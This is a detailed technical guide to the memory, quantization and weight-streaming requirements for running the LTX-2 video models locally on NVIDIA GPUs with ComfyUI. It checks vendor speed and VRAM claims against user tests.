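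The 32 GB minimum makes sense for FP8, since the January model's FP8 checkpoint leaves about 7 GB of a 32 GB card free for working memory, and LTX-2.3's leaves about 5 GB. A 24 GB card can't hold either file in full. The recommended cards make sense for BF16, since 80 GB is enough for all the parts together, including the text encoder.

The table's entry for the full BF16 model on a 32 GB card comes from LTX's guide to consumer GPUs, but the transformer alone is larger than 32 GB. The model can't stay entirely in VRAM on that card and would need streaming, as do the set-ups that LTX elsewhere calls unsupported.

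The 16 GB minimum for LTX-2.5 also depends on conditions that van Weelie's report leaves out. Runpod, a GPU rental company, applies it only to quantized variants, and Open Source For You says it depends on the checkpoint and the quantization. Even the official NVFP4 transformer file, at 18.72 GB, is too large for a 16 GB card, so running LTX-2.5 on one means keeping part of the model in system memory or using a smaller third-party version. Lightricks' own software has an option to keep part of the model in system memory, and the LTX-2.5 model card lists this "CPU offload", together with FP8, as a tip for cards with little VRAM.

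Among NVIDIA's current and recent consumer cards, only the desktop RTX 5090 meets the 32 GB minimum. Some professional workstation cards have more, such as the RTX 6000 Ada with 48 GB.

NVIDIA's much lower figures rely on ComfyUI's weight streaming. In codeshrew's tests on the 24 GB RTX 3090, peak VRAM use was 22.9 GB with the BF16 checkpoint and 23.3 GB with FP8, although the BF16 file is 16 GB larger. In both cases, ComfyUI filled the card and kept the rest of the model in system memory. A user's report that LTX-2 "uses 23 GB" may therefore reflect the card's capacity more than the model's requirements.

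codeshrew concluded that anything below 24 GB was impractical, but tested only the one card. NVIDIA recommends four-second clips at 540p, 24 frames a second and 20 steps for cards with 8 to 16 GB. For 24 GB or more, it recommends 720p with the other settings unchanged. Elsewhere in the same guide, NVIDIA suggests 720p for 16 GB cards too, and three-second clips at 540p for 12 GB cards. In an introduction to AI image and video generation updated in May, NVIDIA (2026) still sent LTX-2 users to the January guide. It recommended 4-bit models for RTX 50 Series cards and FP8 for the 40 Series.

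### LTX Desktop's changing minimum

LTX Desktop, Lightricks' own video editor, can run the model without ComfyUI. An early description of the app, *LTX Desktop*, gives 32 GB of VRAM as a strict minimum for running the model locally. On a Windows PC with less, the app sent every job to LTX's online service.

LTX has since given conflicting memory requirements. Its set-up guide for the version with LTX-2.3 gives a minimum of 32 GB, but recommends an RTX 4090, which has 24 GB, "for production work". A help page for the app recommends 32 GB and says 16 GB "may work" with the app's memory-saving options. The app's FAQ gives 16 GB as the minimum.

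Version 1.3.0, which uses LTX-2.5, raised the minimum again, to 24 GB, and LTX recommends 32 GB. An owner of a 16 GB card who wants to run LTX-2.5 locally will therefore need ComfyUI or Lightricks' Python software instead.

### System memory, disk space and CUDA

LTX's documentation lists 32 GB of system memory as the minimum and recommends 64 GB. A PC whose graphics card has less VRAM may need more than the minimum, because system memory has to hold whatever doesn't fit in VRAM. With FP8, codeshrew's 64 GB PC used about 45 GB of system memory at peak, plus 10 GB of swap (disk space used when memory runs out). With BF16, it used about 50 GB of memory and 33 GB of swap. codeshrew expects a PC with less than 64 GB to run out of memory while loading the model, and recommends setting aside 32 GB of swap as well.

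If memory is tight, LTX suggests having its online service process the prompt, so the PC doesn't have to run the text encoder. This requires an account key and means the prompt leaves the user's computer.

The documentation also lists 100 GB of free disk space as a requirement and recommends at least 200 GB on an SSD. LTX Desktop originally needed 160 GB, and version 1.3.0 needs between 100 and 160 GB, depending on how many add-ons the user installs. A basic ComfyUI set-up needs less space; codeshrew allowed about 70 GB for the January model, its other files and the finished clips.

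CUDA is the NVIDIA software that lets programs use the graphics card for general calculations. LTX's pages disagree about which version the model needs:

| Model | LTX's system requirements | LTX's low-VRAM guide |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2.3 | 11.8 or higher | 13 or higher |
| LTX-2.5 | 12.7 or higher | 13.2 or higher |

codeshrew ran the January model with a set-up that called for CUDA 12.4 or higher, so the strictest figures don't apply to every version. ComfyUI's Windows packages include the CUDA files they need, and most users only have to keep their graphics driver up to date.

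### AMD cards and Macs

van Weelie also reported LTX's claim that LTX-2.5 runs on "any GPU". But the company's documentation lists only NVIDIA cards, and LTX Desktop doesn't support AMD or Intel cards for local generation. It uses the online service on those PCs. ComfyUI itself can run on some AMD cards, but Lightricks' hardware requirements don't cover them.

LTX Desktop at first generated every clip online on Macs too. Version 1.3.0 can generate clips locally on Macs with an Apple M1 chip or later. The processor and GPU in these Macs share one pool of memory, so the VRAM figures for PCs don't apply directly. LTX asks for 48 GB of this shared memory and macOS 26. With 32 GB, the app is limited to five-second clips at 540p.

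### What to expect from each size of card

This table covers the January model in ComfyUI. "Left over" is the VRAM that remains for working memory after the transformer is loaded. The streaming column compares only the transformer's size with the card's VRAM, so the actual amount streamed will be higher because the clip also needs working memory. All the settings are NVIDIA's, at 24 frames a second and 20 steps.

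| VRAM | Example cards | Transformer versions that fit | What needs streaming | Suggested settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | RTX 4060, RTX 5060 | None | At least 6 GB in 4-bit, 12 GB in 8-bit | 540p, 4 seconds |
| 12 GB | RTX 3060, RTX 4070, RTX 5070 | None | At least 2 GB in 4-bit, 8 GB in 8-bit | 540p, 3 seconds |
| 16 GB | RTX 4080, RTX 5070 Ti, RTX 5080 | 4-bit, with under 3 GB left over | At least 3 GB in 8-bit | 540p or 720p, 4 seconds |
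| 24 GB | RTX 3090, RTX 4090 | 8-bit, with about 5 GB left over | At least 12 GB in BF16 | 720p, 4 seconds |
| 32 GB | RTX 5090 | 8-bit, with about 14 GB left over | At least 4 GB in BF16, and part of the model for an 8-second clip at 720p | 720p, 4 seconds |

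## Smaller number formats: FP8 and NVFP4

The 8-bit and 4-bit versions of LTX-2 contain the same weights as the original, rounded so that each takes up less space. This rounding, called quantization, saves memory on any card, but saves computing time only if the GPU can calculate in the smaller format.

### How a computer stores a fraction

BF16, FP8 and NVFP4 are floating-point formats, which work like scientific notation with powers of two instead of ten:

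$$x = \pm\,2^{e} \times (1 + f)$$

One bit holds the sign. Some of the others hold the exponent $e$, which gives the number's rough size, and the rest hold the fraction $f$, which fixes its position between one power of two and the next. For example, the weight 0.013 equals $2^{-7} \times 1.664$. BF16 has seven fraction bits, which give 128 positions for each exponent, and the nearest one to this weight is 0.0130005.

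With fewer exponent bits, a format covers a narrower range of sizes. With fewer fraction bits, it has wider gaps between neighbouring values.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.4% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 6% |
| 4-bit (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 20% |

The errors in the last column apply to numbers well inside each format's range. Errors are larger near the bottom of the range, and the smallest numbers become zero.

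### FP8

The smallest positive FP8 number is about 0.002, and many of a network's weights are smaller than that. Quantization software therefore stores a scale with each tensor (a table of numbers, such as the weights of one layer). In *LTX-2.3 FP8 Quantized*, a user's conversion of the March model, the scale is the largest weight in the tensor divided by 448. Dividing every weight by this scale spreads them over the whole FP8 range, and multiplying by it later restores their original size.

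NVIDIA's posts often call these files "NVFP8", but they use the ordinary FP8 format.

### NVFP4

Four bits can represent only these values and their negatives: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. With one scale for a whole tensor, a single large weight would push most of the others down to zero. NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* describes how NVFP4 avoids this. It divides the tensor into blocks of 16 weights and gives each block its own scale, stored in FP8. A further 32-bit scale covers the whole tensor and keeps the block scales within FP8's range. To recover a weight, the GPU multiplies three numbers:

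$$x = q \times s_{\text{block}} \times s_{\text{tensor}}$$

Here $q$ is the 4-bit value. Suppose the largest weight in a tensor is 0.336, and one of its blocks, whose largest weight is 0.060, contains the five weights in the table below. A common choice for the tensor scale is 0.336 / (6 × 448) = 0.000125. The block scale is then 80, which makes the combined scale 80 × 0.000125 = 0.01 and maps 0.060 to 6, the largest 4-bit value. The weight 0.013 becomes 1.3, which rounds to 1.5 and decodes to 0.015.

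| Original weight | FP8 | NVFP4 | 4 bits with one scale for the tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.056 |
| −0.044 | −0.045 | −0.040 | −0.056 |
| 0.013 | 0.0135 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 0.007 | 0.00675 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.00206 | 0 | 0 |

FP8 keeps all five weights within a few per cent of their original values. NVFP4 rounds the smallest weight to zero and changes 0.007 by more than a quarter, but it preserves which weights are large and which are small. In the last column, three of the five weights are rounded to zero.

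The block scales also take up some space. Sixteen 4-bit weights and one 8-bit scale take 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight, which is 72% less than BF16. An older format, MXFP4, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* compares such a scale to a coarse dial, where the whole block gets the wrong setting if the ideal one lies between two marks.

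### Why a smaller file isn't always faster

A layer multiplies its weights by activations, the numbers that represent the tokens as they pass through the network. The GPU can calculate in 4 bits only if both are in 4 bits. Many quantized files, including GGUF files like Kijai's 8-bit version of LTX-2, shrink only the weights, and the program converts these back to 16 bits before each multiplication. *FLUX.2 on the Spark*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum about an image model, warns that such files bring little or no speed-up and can even be slower. In the post's test, the image model ran about three times as fast once the activations were in 4 bits too.

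Activations are harder to round than weights because they change with every prompt and step. *LTX 2.5 Diffusers NVFP4* reports that 4-bit activations produced "visibly grainy, distorted video", so the published version keeps activations in 16 bits. Its transformer shrinks from 38.0 to 11.1 GB, but the multiplications still run in BF16.

Even a weight-only file can save time indirectly, if it fits in VRAM and the original doesn't.

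### Which cards can calculate in which format

GPUs multiply tables of numbers in special circuits called tensor cores, and each generation's tensor cores accept a fixed set of formats. *Comfy Kitchen*, the library that ComfyUI uses for this work, requires an Ada card or newer to calculate in FP8 and a Blackwell card for NVFP4. In GeForce terms:

| Cards | FP8 file | NVFP4 file |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 30 Series | Less memory | No 4-bit calculation |
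| RTX 40 Series | Less memory, faster calculation | Less memory if it loads, no 4-bit calculation |
| RTX 50 Series | Less memory, faster calculation | Less memory, fastest calculation |

An RTX 4090 can load some NVFP4 files through a fallback that doesn't use 4-bit hardware, as DDB did in *LTX-2.5 ComfyUI Quants by DDB*. Because of this fallback, a slow NVFP4 run on an RTX 40 card doesn't indicate how NVFP4 performs on the cards it was made for.

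NVFP4 can also run slowly on RTX 50 cards. ComfyUI runs on PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, and each PyTorch build is made for a particular CUDA version. In a post from the week of the January release, ComfyUI warned that NVFP4 acceleration needs a PyTorch build for CUDA 13.0, with "cu130" in its version number. With an older build, the model still works and the finished clip shows no sign of a problem, but denoising can take up to twice as long as with FP8. *Comfy Kitchen*'s ready-made CUDA files also need NVIDIA driver 580 or newer.

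### The new kernels

A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU. It reads numbers from VRAM, calculates with them and writes the result back. Multiplying large tables involves so much arithmetic that reading and writing take up little of the time. In simpler operations, the GPU spends most of its time waiting for memory. Kernel fusion combines several operations into one kernel, so the GPU reads and writes the numbers only once.

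NVIDIA's *Open Source AI Tool Upgrades Speed Up LLM and Diffusion Models* (2026) lists the kernels that came with the January update:

- Fused quantization helps with FP8. Activations come out of most operations in 16 bits, so the program has to convert them before the next multiplication. For a five-second clip at 1920×1088, a separate conversion kernel reads 267 MB and writes about 134 MB. This takes an RTX 5090 only about 0.2 milliseconds, but it happens several times in each of the 48 blocks, at every pass. A fused kernel does the conversion together with neighbouring work.
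- Fused dequantization does the reverse for cards older than the RTX 40 Series. These have to turn FP8 weights back into 16-bit numbers before they can use them.
- RMS and RoPE fusion joins two operations that are part of every block. RMS normalization rescales each token's numbers so that they don't grow or shrink from layer to layer. RoPE, the position encoding, rotates pairs of numbers by an angle that depends on the token's place in the frame and in time, which is how attention can tell where a token is. Both need very little arithmetic per number. This change works with every number format, so BF16 users benefit as well.

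*ltx-kernels*, a set of kernels for Lightricks' own Python software, also fuses normalization with position encoding and includes separate multiplication code for FP8 and NVFP4. Optimizations like these are therefore also available outside ComfyUI.

NVIDIA's list also includes mixed precision, which lets one model use several formats. Developers can then use 16 bits for the layers most affected by rounding. *LTX-2.3 FP8 Quantized* keeps the first transformer block and the last five in 16 bits.

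Lightricks does the same in its 4-bit files. In *ltx 2.5 nvfp4 convrot*, rockerBOO inspected the official NVFP4 file for LTX-2.5 tensor by tensor and found that 56 of the 224 weight tensors in the feed-forward layers were still in BF16. These tensors belonged to the last six blocks and to the connectors that prepare the prompt. rockerBOO found no documentation of this choice.

### Testing the speed figures

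NVIDIA's speed claims changed between January and March, and in January they weren't even consistent with one another:

| Date and source | NVFP4 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| January, CES announcement | "up to 3x" | 2× |
| January, developer post | 3× on average | 2× on average |
| January, LTX-2 guide | not mentioned | up to 2× for LTX-2 |
| March, GDC announcement | 2.5× | 1.7× |

"Up to 3x" and "an average of 3x" can both be right only if every model gained the same amount. The January figures cover several image and video models, and NVIDIA gave no separate NVFP4 result for LTX-2.

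Some of the gain also comes from changes unrelated to number formats. Fukuyama wrote in the March announcement, *NVIDIA and ComfyUI Streamline Local AI Video Generation for Game Developers*, that ComfyUI had become 40% faster on RTX cards since September and had added support for NVFP4 and FP8. "All combined", these changes made it 2.5 times as fast with NVFP4 and 1.7 times as fast with FP8. If those totals include the 40%, the formats alone account for speedups of about 1.8× and 1.2×. NVIDIA used the same wording in January, and the same calculation with its January figures gives 2.1× for NVFP4. That is close to the roughly 2× that ComfyUI reported for NVFP4 alone after tests on an RTX 5070 Ti and a workstation card.

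Fukuyama's post gives the settings for the LTX-2 test as an RTX 5090, 512×768, 100 frames and 20 steps. (100 frames isn't a valid length for LTX-2, so the clip probably had 97.) This is a very small clip, which is the most favourable case for NVFP4. ComfyUI's 4-bit support applies to linear layers, which multiply activations by stored weights, and NVIDIA puts the speed-up there at three to four times. Attention uses no stored weights when it compares tokens, so it doesn't get the same benefit, and its share of the computation grows with the size of the clip.

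The next table extends the earlier estimate of LTX-2's compute, on the assumption that linear layers run three to four times as fast and attention doesn't speed up.

| Clip | Attention's share of the work in BF16 | Estimated speed-up of a whole pass |
|---|---|---|
| 512×768, 97 frames | 12% | 2.4–2.9× |
| 1280×704, 121 frames | 28% | 1.9–2.2× |
| 1920×1088, 121 frames | 48% | 1.5–1.6× |
| 3840×2176, 121 frames | 79% | 1.2× |

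A 2.5× speed-up is plausible at NVIDIA's test size, but a user who generates at 1080p should expect much less, and 4-bit weights would hardly speed up native 4K. Attention code that also uses fewer bits can increase these speed-ups, but loading, decoding and any layers left in BF16 reduce the speed-up for the whole job.

A user's test at more typical settings supports the lower range. In *LTX 2.3 quants*, Hippotes timed the distilled LTX-2.3 on an RTX 5090 with PyTorch 2.10 and CUDA 13.0. The run used eight steps at 960×544 with 121 frames, then doubled the width and height and used four more steps. The text encoder had already processed the prompt.

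| Format | Time | Speed compared with BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 87 s | 1× |
| FP8 | 61 s | 1.4× |
| NVFP4, some parts in BF16 | 57 s | 1.5× |
| NVFP4 | 54 s | 1.6× |

Even these ratios probably overstate the benefit of the smaller formats, because the BF16 model is too large for the card's 32 GB and ComfyUI has to stream part of it. The gap between FP8 and NVFP4, which depends less on streaming, is only 13%. Hippotes also used SageAttention in all the runs, which computes attention with fewer bits.

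ComfyUI's developers saw a similar gap with another model. In June, Aca233 complained in *The sampling acceleration from nvfp4 quantization in Krea2 is not significant* that the NVFP4 version of the image model Krea 2 was hardly faster than FP8. A member of the ComfyUI team replied that the wrong file might have been uploaded, then posted a new one that was about 15% faster than FP8 on an RTX 5090. Some layers couldn't use 4-bit multiplication because it reduced image quality too much.

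For most RTX 50 owners, the large speedup comes from switching from BF16 to FP8. NVFP4 is slightly faster than FP8, but its main advantage is its smaller size.

### Testing the memory figures

From January to March, NVIDIA's figures for VRAM savings stayed at 60% with NVFP4 and 40% with FP8. The number of bits each format uses per weight limits the savings to 72% for NVFP4 and 50% for FP8, which a model reaches only if every weight is converted.

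NVIDIA gave a lower figure of about 30% for the reduction in size of LTX-2's FP8 file. The actual reduction is the 37% found earlier, going by the size of the BF16 file that jacobitterman uploaded. FP8 halves the space a weight needs, so Lightricks must have converted about three quarters of the original file and left the rest unchanged. A 30% reduction would mean it had converted only 60%. NVIDIA may have mixed decimal and binary gigabytes, as codeshrew did, which would give 33%.

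With NVFP4, the saving depends on who made the file and how much they left in 16 bits:

| What the file contains | Made by | BF16 | NVFP4 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 transformer | Lightricks, extracted by DeepBeepMeep | 38 GB | 14.5 GB | 62% |
| LTX-2.5 distilled transformer | Lightricks | 42.0 GB | 18.7 GB | 55% |
| LTX-2.5 distilled transformer | DDB | 42.0 GB | 13.6 GB | 68% |
| LTX-2.5 distilled transformer, without connectors | *LTX 2.5 Diffusers NVFP4* | 38.0 GB | 11.1 GB | 71% |

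rockerBOO, in *sulphur 2 nvfp4*, got from 46 GB to 22 GB with a complete checkpoint of a model based on LTX-2.3, a saving of 52%. NVIDIA's 60% is therefore about right for the January transformer and somewhat too high for the later official file.

These are savings in file size, but NVIDIA's claim is about VRAM. A clip's working memory doesn't shrink in proportion to the weights, and the other parts of the model may stay in BF16. In *LTX 2 FP8*, Unsloth, which makes tools for running and training models, reports measured memory use of about 37 GB with an 8-bit transformer and 55 GB with the original. Total memory use fell by only a third, although the transformer shrank by half. The smaller files also loaded in 21 to 25 seconds, instead of 82 to 92.

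### Which quantized files exist

The full LTX-2 model was available in NVFP4 by 12 January at the latest, according to an early version of Lightricks' model card. NVIDIA contradicted itself about this in January. Its CES announcement and one paragraph of its developer post included LTX-2 among the models with both NVFP4 and FP8 checkpoints, but a later part of the same post and the quick start guide listed only BF16 and FP8.

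| Version | Official FP8 | Official NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | Full and distilled models, January | Full model, January |
| LTX-2.3 | Full model on 5 March, distilled by 16 March | Full model by 16 March |
| LTX-2.5 | No file, but Lightricks' Python software can convert while loading | Distilled model, 11 August |

The dates for LTX-2.3 come from Hippotes' log. When NVIDIA advertised a speed-up of up to 2.5× for LTX-2.3 at GDC, the official NVFP4 file was still "coming soon". Hippotes had already published homemade NVFP4 versions on 9 March.

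According to the *LTX-2.3 NVFP4 Model Card*, Lightricks made the official NVFP4 model with quantization-aware distillation rather than a simple conversion. This method trains the 4-bit model to reproduce the original's output, so that its weights adjust to the rounding. Lightricks also announced a distilled NVFP4 model in the card but gave no date. In the meantime, users could take Hippotes' version, or load the official full model and add the distillation as a LoRA.

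For LTX-2.5, Lightricks published both the full and the distilled transformer in INT8, for ComfyUI only. INT8 stores whole numbers from −128 to 127 and a scale. All three RTX generations can multiply 8-bit integers, so the format is useful on RTX 30 cards too. Its evenly spaced values represent weights poorly when a few are very large, so the files use ConvRot, which mixes groups of weights (256 at a time in DDB's versions) to spread an unusually large value over the whole group before rounding.

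The official NVFP4 file for LTX-2.5 didn't work in ComfyUI at first. In *LTX-2.5 distilled NVFP4 fails in ComfyUI*, a user with an RTX 5090 and the right CUDA version reported a size mismatch between two tables, 4,096 against 2,048. Two 4-bit weights share one byte, so a packed table looks half as wide as it is, and ComfyUI had probably tried to use it without unpacking it. The INT8 file worked with the same template. Lightricks later replied that it had fixed the problem.

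Users have released some of the missing versions. DDB offers the full LTX-2.5 model in NVFP4, and *LTX-2.5 FP8 + NVFP4 Quantized Weights* includes an FP8 transformer of about 21 GB.

### What happens to the picture

NVIDIA's evidence that NVFP4 preserves quality comes from a language model. When NVIDIA converted DeepSeek-R1-0528 from FP8 to NVFP4, its scores fell by 1% or less on most of seven tests and rose by 2% on a mathematics test. These results provide little evidence about whether faces and moving objects look right in a video.

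Unsloth tested LTX-2 in 8-bit formats. It generated clips with the original and quantized models from the same seed, the number that determines the starting noise, and compared their first frames using LPIPS. This metric uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people, and identical images score 0.

| Model | INT8 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2, full model | 0.24 | 0.26 |
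| LTX-2.3, distilled model | 0.42 | 0.50 |

According to Unsloth, the LTX-2.3 frames are still sharp and well formed, but their composition differs more from the original's. Unsloth ran the same quantized model twice with one seed and got identical frames, so the difference isn't random variation. Small rounding errors in the early denoising steps, when the layout takes shape, can lead to a different picture.

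The LPIPS score can rise without the picture getting worse, for example if the sloth in Unsloth's test prompt sits further to the left. The scores matter most to someone who tests ideas with an 8-bit model and plans to make the final clip in BF16 from the same seed, because the final clip may look quite different. They don't cover movement or sound. Unsloth also made its own 8-bit files, which may not behave like Lightricks' official ones.

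There is less evidence on NVFP4 video. Hippotes found the smaller formats "a bit 'fuzzy' around the edges", with good motion, sound and lighting, but this is one person's impression of homemade files. The grainy video from 4-bit activations came from a model converted without retraining, so the official LTX-2.3 file may not have the same problem. DDB planned a same-seed comparison but hadn't completed it when the files came out, and rockerBOO checked only that the LTX-2.5 version ran and produced a valid clip. None of these tests was a blind comparison of official NVFP4 clips with BF16 ones.

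## Weight streaming: using system memory when the card is full

When LTX-2's transformer and a clip's working memory don't fit in VRAM together, ComfyUI streams some of the weights from system memory. The added time depends on how much data has to move, how fast the PCIe slot is, and how much of the copying happens while the GPU is calculating.

### One pass on a full card

The 8-bit transformer (20.4 GB) doesn't fit on an RTX 5080 with 16 GB. If Windows and the clip's working memory use 4 GB, about 13 GB is left for weights. Each of the transformer's 48 blocks is about 0.43 GB, so roughly 31 can stay on the card while the other 17 are kept in system memory.

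Suppose the first 31 blocks stay in VRAM, where the GPU can run them directly. For the 32nd, ComfyUI copies the weights over PCIe, the link between the motherboard and the card. The GPU uses them once, and then the weights of a later block replace them. The weights don't change during generation, so they don't need to be copied back. But every pass needs all 48 blocks, so the same 7.2 GB crosses the link each time. A 20-step run with a negative prompt makes 40 passes, which adds up to almost 290 GB for a single clip. The total halves if the program processes the two passes of each step together, since one copy of a block then serves both.

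If system memory also fills up, Windows moves some of the data in memory to the page file on disk. A fast SSD reads about 7 GB a second, so fetching the 17 blocks from it would take about a second per pass. An older SATA SSD, at about 0.5 GB a second, would take 14 seconds.

### Pinned memory and asynchronous copying

The card can't safely copy data directly from ordinary system memory because the operating system can move the data or write it to disk at any time. The driver first copies the data into pinned memory, which the operating system has to leave in place, and then sends it to the card, according to the PyTorch forum thread *How is explicit pin_memory different from just calling .to*. A program that keeps its weights in pinned memory from the start avoids the extra copy.

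Pinned memory also lets the card copy asynchronously, fetching block 33 while it is still computing block 32. The Diffusers software can do this too. Hugging Face's *Reduce memory usage* recommends system memory of twice the model's size, which would be 76 GB for LTX-2's transformer in BF16.

Other programs can't use pinned memory, and a reply in *Should we set non_blocking to True?* warns that too much of it slows down the whole computer. Programs also tend to hold on to it, and PyTorch's *Pinned memory* (2026) describes software that sets aside pinned buffers at startup and keeps them until it closes. Pinning can therefore make things worse on a PC with little system memory. In *Reduce RAM usage, fix VRAM OOMs, and fix Windows shared memory spilling*, a proposed change to ComfyUI, rattus128 (2026) advised an LTX-2 user with 32 GB to try running with and without pinned memory.

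When the whole model fits in VRAM, its weights are copied to the card only once, during loading, so faster copying makes no real difference to the speed of the denoising steps.

### How much time streaming adds

For one pass, the added time is roughly:

$$t_{\text{added}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{G}{B} - t_{\text{overlap}}\right)$$

$G$ is the size of the weights to copy, in gigabytes, $B$ is the bandwidth of the link in gigabytes per second, and $t_{\text{overlap}}$ is the copying time that overlaps with computation. PCIe 4.0 carries almost 2 GB/s per lane, or 15.8 GB/s with 8 lanes and 31.5 GB/s with 16. PCIe 5.0 doubles these figures.

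This table shows the copying time per pass with no overlap. The calculation again reserves 4 GB of VRAM for everything other than weights and uses the link's theoretical speed, which real transfers don't quite reach.

| Card and transformer | Weights to copy | PCIe 4.0, 8 lanes | PCIe 4.0, 16 lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB, 8-bit | 15.8 GB | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |
| 12 GB, 8-bit | 11.5 GB | 0.7 s | 0.4 s |
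| 16 GB, 8-bit | 7.2 GB | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |
| 24 GB, BF16 | 16.2 GB | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |

If copying overlaps well with computing, most of this time is no longer added to the total. Copying one 8-bit block takes 27 milliseconds over 8 lanes, or 13 over 16. The earlier H100 test works out to about 25 milliseconds of computing per block for a five-second 720p clip. The consumer cards in the table compute more slowly than an H100, so the next block should arrive before they finish the current one.

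Small clips leave less computing time in which to load the weights. Halving the width and height cuts the computing for a 720p pass to about a fifth, but the weights stay the same size. Streaming therefore slows a low-resolution preview by a larger percentage than a long, detailed clip. The RTX 4060, RTX 5060 and RTX 5060 Ti are among the cards that need streaming most, and they also have the narrower 8-lane PCIe link.

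ComfyUI turned on asynchronous copying and pinned memory for all NVIDIA cards in December 2025, shortly before the LTX-2 weights came out. ComfyUI reported that using both raised denoising speed by 10 to 50%, depending on the hardware and the model. It tested an RTX 3070 with 8 GB, an RTX 4070 Ti with 12 GB and an RTX 5070 Ti with 16 GB, all on PCIe 4.0 with 16 lanes. The gains were smaller with 8 lanes, and ComfyUI expects larger ones with PCIe 5.0.

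### NVIDIA's eight-second clip

An example in NVIDIA's January guide looks much worse. An RTX 5090 generates a four-second 720p clip in about 25 seconds, but an eight-second clip, which needs weight streaming, takes three minutes, about seven times as long.

Some of that is extra computing. At 24 frames a second, the clips have 13 and 25 latent frames, so the longer one has 1.9 times as many tokens. It would take 48 seconds if computing time grew in proportion to the number of tokens, and 92 seconds if it grew with the square of that number, as self-attention does. The earlier estimate, which combines the two kinds of work, gives about 59 seconds. That leaves about two minutes unexplained, or about one and a half if all the work grew with the square.

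This assumes that both runs used the same settings and that the timings cover the same stages. NVIDIA doesn't specify the checkpoint, but it must have been quantized, because the BF16 transformer wouldn't have fit in VRAM even for the short clip.

Copying weights can't account for two minutes either. Even if none of the 8-bit transformer stayed on the card and all 20.4 GB crossed the link in each of 40 passes, without overlapping computation, the copying would take 13 seconds over PCIe 5.0 with 16 lanes, or 26 seconds over PCIe 4.0.

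A more likely cause is the way Windows handles a full card. It can move data from VRAM into "shared GPU memory", which is system memory, and the GPU then has to reach that data through the slot. This can happen to the clip's working data as well as the weights, and the GPU reads and writes working data many times in every pass. rattus128's proposal, posted a week after the LTX-2 release, aimed to prevent this. One user replied that the problem was the "main pain point" and made generation extremely slow. Decoding may also have run short of VRAM. NVIDIA's example shows what can happen when a clip needs more VRAM than the card has, but weight streaming itself probably slows generation less than the example suggests.

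### Dynamic VRAM

The ComfyUI team merged rattus128's change on 1 February 2026, and the stable version later included it under the name Dynamic VRAM. Until then, ComfyUI estimated how much memory a run would need and decided in advance how much of the model to load. The run could crash if the estimate was too low, and VRAM went unused if it was too high.

Dynamic VRAM reserves addresses for all the weights, which takes up no VRAM, then loads each weight when a layer first uses it, so it doesn't need an estimate. If there is room, the weight stays on the card for the next pass. Otherwise, ComfyUI makes a temporary copy and discards it when the layer has finished. If the working data grows during a run, ComfyUI removes low-priority weights to make space. According to *AI Model Dynamic Offloader for ComfyUI*, the component's documentation, ComfyUI then records where in the model it started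 removing weights and streams everything beyond that point without first trying to fit it on the card.

The change also affects system memory. In January, MeiYi-dev, who ran LTX-2 with 16 GB of VRAM and 32 GB of system memory, described the old behaviour in a comment on the proposal. Before decoding, ComfyUI moved the whole transformer into system memory, which already held the text encoder and other parts, so the PC began writing to the page file. Decoding in tiles needed only 4 GB of VRAM, so most of the move was unnecessary. When the prompt changed, ComfyUI had to load the text encoder and then the transformer from disk again.

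With Dynamic VRAM, ComfyUI drops weights from the card. According to ComfyUI, the operating system can also discard the copy in system memory, because the original file is still on the disk. Reading that file again is faster than writing the weights to the page file and reading them back. Task Manager may still show high memory use, since Windows keeps the weights in memory until another program needs the space.

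rattus128 published timings for the image model Flux 2 on an RTX 5090. Other software was using 8 GB of its VRAM, so about 15 GB of the model had to stay in system memory:

| | Before | With Dynamic VRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average denoising step | 1.27 s | 1.41 s |
| Whole job | 39.6 s | 34.8 s |

The steps look slower because ComfyUI now loads the model during the first step instead of before it, but the whole job took 12% less time. ComfyUI therefore asks users to compare total times when they report performance problems. It also reported substantial speedups for the video model Wan 2.2 on an RTX 5060, in PCs with 32 and 64 GB of system memory. That test used very small clips of 320×320 pixels, and neither test included LTX-2.

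Dynamic VRAM didn't help with GGUF files, which many owners of small cards use. When a user named zwukong tried an early version with LTX-2 in GGUF, it ran at a quarter of the previous speed and used more system memory. A ComfyUI developer replied that GGUF depends on add-on nodes that didn't yet support the new system. In a later update, ComfyUI began prompting users to try its own formats before turning Dynamic VRAM off. Dynamic VRAM also can't prevent the shared-memory problem in WSL, which runs Linux programs inside Windows, because those programs can't detect how Windows is managing the card.

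### Cosmos 3 Nano on a 12 GB card

In November, NVIDIA (2026) published a guide to running its Cosmos 3 Nano model on a card with 12 GB of memory. The model generates video for training robots and has 16 billion weights. Its transformer takes up 30.3 GB in BF16, so most of it has to stay in system memory. The software copies one block at a time to the card and, if there is room, fetches the next while the GPU computes. It normally uses each copy for both guidance passes.

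NVIDIA's tests used a clip of 189 frames, or 7.9 seconds, and 35 steps. 9bow (2026), in *12GB GPU에서 Cosmos 3 Nano 실행*, a Korean summary of the guide, lists these times:

| Card | Frame size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 (12 GB) | 1280×720 | 2,625 s (44 minutes) |
| RTX 5070 (12 GB) | 848×480 | 850 s |
| RTX 5070 (12 GB) | 432×240 | 208 s |
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 1280×720 | 1,017 s |

Moving weights between system memory and the card accounts for less than 3% of the 44 minutes that TechRepublic's *Nvidia Cosmos 3 Nano on RTX 5070* (2026) attributed to it, even if none of the copying overlaps with computation. Copying the full transformer 35 times moves about 1,060 GB, which takes 34 seconds over PCIe 4.0 with 16 lanes and 67 seconds with 8.

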